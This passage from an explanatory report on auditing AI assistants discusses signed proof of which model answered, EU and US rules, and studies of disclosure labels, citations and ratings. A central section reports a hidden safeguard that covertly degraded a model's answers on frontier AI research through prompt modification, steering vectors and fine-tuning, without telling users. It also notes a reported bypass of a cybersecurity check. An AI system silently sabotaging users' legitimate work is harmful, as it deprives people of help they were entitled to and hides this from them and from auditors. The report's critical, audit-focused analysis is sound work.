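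Signed proof of which model ran would work roughly as follows. The company and the auditor agree on a version of the model and compute its hash, a short string that changes if any part of the model changes. When a question arrives, special hardware records the hash of the model in use, the time, and hashes of the question and the answer. The hardware then signs the record with a secret key that the company's software can't read, and the auditor checks the signature with a matching public key. If the company signs the record with ordinary software instead, the signature proves only that the company made the statement. Signed proof from the hardware could help a customer who suspects that a supplier is passing requests to another company's model, as Anthropic alleged Moonshot did.

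### The hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. The launch post described safeguards for three subjects: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation. If a check flagged a request on any of these, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered and the user got a notice. A fourth safeguard appeared only in the 319-page system card. It covered work on building the most advanced language models, such as designing the chips or systems that train them, and users got no notice when it applied.

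News reports disagree about what this safeguard did. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users*, wrote that Fable would silently default to a less capable model. WinBuzzer described the hidden safeguard as a defence against distillation. Anthropic has since replaced the original passage, but Willison (2026), in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*, copied it, and it contradicts both accounts. The distillation safeguard was visible from the start. As for the hidden one, "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The same model answered, but Anthropic's software limited how well it did so. The card gave three examples of the methods:

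- Prompt modification changes the text that the model receives.
- Steering vectors are numbers that software adds to the model's internal calculations to push its behaviour in some direction.
- Parameter-efficient fine-tuning trains a small set of weights to change how the model behaves.

The revised version, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), confirms this. It describes the first version of the safeguard as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities".

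Fable 5 did write the weakened answers, so a label naming the model would have been accurate but would not have revealed the weakening. Signed proof could also have missed the change, unless the record also covered the prompt, any steering vectors and any added weights. Modifying the prompt is also a selection step, because it determines what the model is told. Anthropic used its safeguard on technical requests, but a developer could use the same method to add an instruction about which sources to prefer on rent control.

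Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Researchers objected within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several of them. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access in "an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, called the policy "secret sabotage". In a post that WinBuzzer reproduces, he also warned that it could silently damage all sorts of work, including his own. A researcher whose experiment failed couldn't have known whether the cause was a bad idea or bad help from the model.

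Some critics objected to the restriction itself, and more disclosure would not answer their complaints. Jeremy Howard argued that Anthropic was letting itself use the top model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried. Behnam Neyshabur, a former Anthropic employee, thought concentrating these abilities would slow science.

Anthropic changed the policy within about a day. In a statement reproduced in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company apologised and called the hidden design "the wrong tradeoff". It kept the restriction but stopped hiding it, so a flagged request in the apps now triggers the same visible fallback as the other checks. Developers using the API get a reason for the refusal, and some other Claude products switch automatically and record an event.

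An auditor can miss a notice that appears outside the answer. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, it recorded the switch in a separate log entry and not in the text of the answer, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*. Testers who saved only the answers would have credited Fable 5 with work by Opus 4.8. On a set of graduate-level science questions, the testing company Vals AI published a score for Fable 5 of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 retried the questions Fable refused, and 55.56% when each refusal counted as a failure.

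### The case for hiding a safeguard

In the same statement, Anthropic explained why it had hidden the safeguard. Someone who wants to get past a visible check can keep rewording a request until the notice stops appearing, so a visible check has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic wrote that it could aim a hidden check more narrowly and release the model sooner, with very few false positives (harmless requests that trigger the check). After making the safeguard visible, the company warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the checks.

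People find ways around visible checks. After Amazon reported a technique that got past one of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic trained a better check. Anthropic kept the new check visible, so users still get a notice when it blocks a request.

The argument for secrecy is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own choices at launch. The company gave notice for cybersecurity and biology, where getting past a check could help someone carry out an attack, but not for a subject where the danger was less direct. A company can also make probing expensive without hiding anything. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some requests it blocks before the model has written anything, to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards.

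Hiding a safeguard also makes an outside audit very difficult. If the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, an auditor needs a random sample of about 10,000 to have a 95% chance of including at least one affected request. The auditor would then have to recognise any weakened answers among thousands of ordinary ones.

On political questions, the worry about probing is that people could use what they learn to influence the assistant's answers, rather than to attack a computer network. A landlords' association that learned which sources an assistant prefers on rent control, for example, could write pages to match. A company could reasonably publish its general rule, such as looking for at least one good source on each side, and show the exact formula for ranking pages only to auditors.

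### Warnings that a selection is slanted

Disclosure can also aim to protect readers from a slant that remains. Epstein and colleagues tested this alongside their replication of the ranking effect, which used the 2015 British election. Most participants saw results that favoured either David Cameron or Ed Miliband. The replication gave no warning. In a second experiment, a banner warned that the rankings favoured a named candidate. In a third, people saw the banner and a mark beside each result showing whom it favoured.

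| | No alert | Banner | Banner and marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in the number choosing the favoured candidate (VMP) | 39.0% | 22.1% | 13.8% |
| People who showed awareness of the bias | 8.1% | 21.5% | 23.4% |

Correcting the selection worked better than warning people about it. The detailed alert removed nearly two thirds of the effect, and the banner alone removed less than half. Epstein and colleagues eliminated the effect completely only when they alternated results that favoured each candidate.

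Noticing the bias without help did not protect people. Among those who were given no alert, the VMP was 67.9% for people who showed awareness of the bias and 36.8% for the rest. Fewer than 100 people in that experiment showed awareness, and they may have been easier to persuade for other reasons. Even so, the result gives companies little reason to rely on readers to spot bias themselves.

The alerts seem to have worked partly by sending people further down the list. People who saw the detailed alert spent more time and clicked more around the sixteenth result, where the list began to favour the other candidate. A finished AI answer has no further results to open, so a warning there may do less unless it links to the missing side.

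### Telling people about an assistant's instructions

Telling people only that they are dealing with an AI seems to have little effect. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 British adults talk to a chatbot that argued for an assigned policy. The researchers chose 60 policies on which an earlier study had found people fairly easy to persuade. Everyone got the same chatbot, and only the disclosure differed.

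| Disclosure | Average shift towards the chatbot's position, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The same label, with the chatbot's purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The label added almost no information, because 98% to 99% of people in every group already knew they had talked to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) found much the same with written policy messages, although older people reacted somewhat more negatively to the AI label than to a human one.

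The third version quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. This is close to publishing a system prompt, except that people saw the relevant lines just before they started talking. If a restaurant chain told its assistant to stress the costs of a higher minimum wage, quoting that instruction beside the chat would reach every user, while publishing it on the company's website would reach few.

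The experiment can't separate the effects of the purpose, the method and the order to conceal it. Its chatbot was also built to persuade, while an assistant with a one-sided retriever may have no such instruction to quote. Somebody also has to check that the quoted instructions are the real ones, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want such disclosures to be binding and open to audit.

A warning can also make people doubt things that are true. In an experiment with 2,144 people, *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) found that a warning that ChatGPT was biased towards the other party weakened its influence, even though it was correcting misconceptions. A warning should therefore describe a slant that someone has measured on the subject in question. A general notice that "AI may be biased" could lead readers to dismiss a good correction without identifying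 which side was missing.

### Links, layouts and ratings

Citations make people trust an answer more, even when the citations are bad. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, ran a preregistered experiment with 4,927 people, representative of American adults, on questions such as whether gun control reduces crime. Reference links raised trust in AI answers and willingness to share them, and broken or invented links did so as much as valid ones. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, found that even random citations raised trust, though trust was lower among people who checked the citations.

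Most people don't check an AI's sources. *Not All Transparency Is Equal* (He and Liu, 2025) asked 394 Americans to write a short essay on a disputed policy with the help of an AI. Some saw no sources, and the rest saw them in one of four layouts.

| Layout | Times a person hovered over sources | Times a person clicked on sources |
|---|---|---|
| List that opens on request | 3.8 | 0.85 |
| Card that appears over a citation | 5.2 | 0.32 |
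| List at the end of the answer | 26.7 | Infrequent |
| Sidebar lined up with the text | 24.0 | Infrequent |

People looked at sources far more often when the sources were already on the screen, but most people never opened one. So a rating, or a note such as "all four sources oppose rent control", has to be visible without a click.

The sidebar was also the only layout that significantly increased people's agreement with the claim they were writing about. This worrying result could be a false positive, because it is one of 72 estimates in the study's two main tables, and three or four of those would look significant by chance. He and Liu (2026) used the same layouts and questions in a later paper, *Seeing to Think?*, and report that as the number of citations grew, people with the sidebar wrote essays that scored higher for critical thinking than people with other layouts did.

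An explanation from the AI is a riskier aid. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of helping people check facts that an AI had extracted from documents. The model's explanations let people decide quickly but made them less likely to catch its errors. For rent control, this is a reason to show the passage behind a claim rather than have the assistant explain why its sources are fair.

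Ratings change what people believe, at least when shown beside headlines. In *AI Credibility Signals Outrank Institutions and Engagement in Shaping News Perception* (2025), people judged news headlines that carried a verdict from ChatGPT, ranging from accurate to inaccurate, and their own ratings closely followed it. A wrong rating could presumably mislead them just as easily, so a company that puts ratings beside citations should name the rater, link to the method and show which sites are unrated.

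Companies have little commercial reason to do any of this voluntarily. Yang analysed comparisons of AI search systems and found that neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited news significantly affected which answers users preferred. If users don't reward a balanced selection, the pressure for it must come from auditors, customers who require it in their contracts, or the law.

### What European law reaches

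Two European Union laws matter most here. The AI Act regulates AI systems and the models behind them, and the Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates online services, with extra duties for the largest.

Article 50 of the AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. It requires providers to make sure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system, unless this is obvious. It also requires AI-generated content to be marked and deepfakes to be disclosed. Readers don't learn from these disclosures which model answered, what it searched for or what instructions it had. The hidden safeguard in Fable 5 would have met the first requirement, since its users knew they were talking to an AI. The experiment by Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggests that telling people they are talking to an AI will, on its own, do little to reduce a chatbot's influence.

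The AI Act has also placed duties on providers of general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. They must keep technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on their models, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties can help an auditor who suspects that a slant comes from training, but they don't require a record of what the model did when it answered a particular question, such as one about rent control.

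The DSA comes closer to the selection steps. It requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems, which choose and rank what users see. It places wider duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, once the European Commission has formally designated them. Each of these services must:

- assess the risks its systems pose to civic debate and elections, among other things, and reduce them
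- pay for an independent audit every year
- offer at least one version of any recommender system that doesn't rely on profiling the user
- explain the design and logic of its algorithms to regulators who ask
- give vetted researchers access to data for studying these risks

An AI feature inside a designated service falls under that service's duties. Google Search and Bing have been designated since 2023, so Google's AI Overviews are covered. In March 2024 the Commission asked the providers of both search engines how they were managing the risks of generative AI. Grok is also covered where X builds it into its platform, and the Commission opened an investigation into that integration in January 2026.

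A standalone assistant is a harder case, because the EU wrote the DSA for platforms and search engines. OpenAI reported about 120 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search feature for the six months to September 2025, far above the threshold. But the extra duties begin four months after the Commission notifies a company of its designation, not when a service passes the threshold, so an auditor who wants to rely on them should first check whether the assistant is on the Commission's public list.

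Even for a designated service, the DSA gives readers no right to see the searches behind a particular answer. The published risk assessments and audit reports describe systems as a whole, and the detailed data goes to regulators and vetted researchers.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest borrowing from a third EU law, on political advertising. It requires political advertisements to name their sponsors and, if they use personal data to target people, to explain the logic of the targeting. The law doesn't govern AI chatbots, but a similar rule could require an assistant to disclose who paid for an instruction to favour one side.

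### What US purchasing rules reach

The main US federal rules on AI neutrality are conditions for selling to the government. An executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, told agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. Under "truth-seeking", a model must put accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not intentionally build partisan judgements into its answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write these principles into their contracts.

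The order lets a vendor meet its duty to disclose such judgements by sharing its system prompt, specifications, evaluations or similar documents. An agency could find a written rule in these, like xAI's instruction to ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump. But the word "intentionally" leaves out much of what audits find. A retriever that returns more articles from the asker's own side, or an index that lacks the newspapers that block it, can slant an answer without anyone intending it. The truth-seeking principle might cover some of these cases, but the order doesn't name a standard of fairness or a way to measure it, so two agencies could test the same assistant and disagree.

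The table sets these rules against the selection steps.

| Rule | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50 | Whether people know they are dealing with an AI | Prompts, routing, searches, retrieval and personas |
| AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | Training and documentation | Choices made after a question arrives |
| DSA, duties on designated services | Ranking and other algorithms, including AI features in search | Assistants without a designation, and the record behind a single answer |
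| US purchasing rules | Deliberate slant in models that agencies buy, including in system prompts | Products sold to the public, and most unintended slant from retrieval |

An agency or company that buys an assistant can ask for more than these rules require. In its contract, it could demand notice of every model change, a dated copy of each system prompt, records of the searches run and pages read for a sample of answers, and permission to run paired tests. A person using the free version has no contract to negotiate and depends on what the provider chooses to show.
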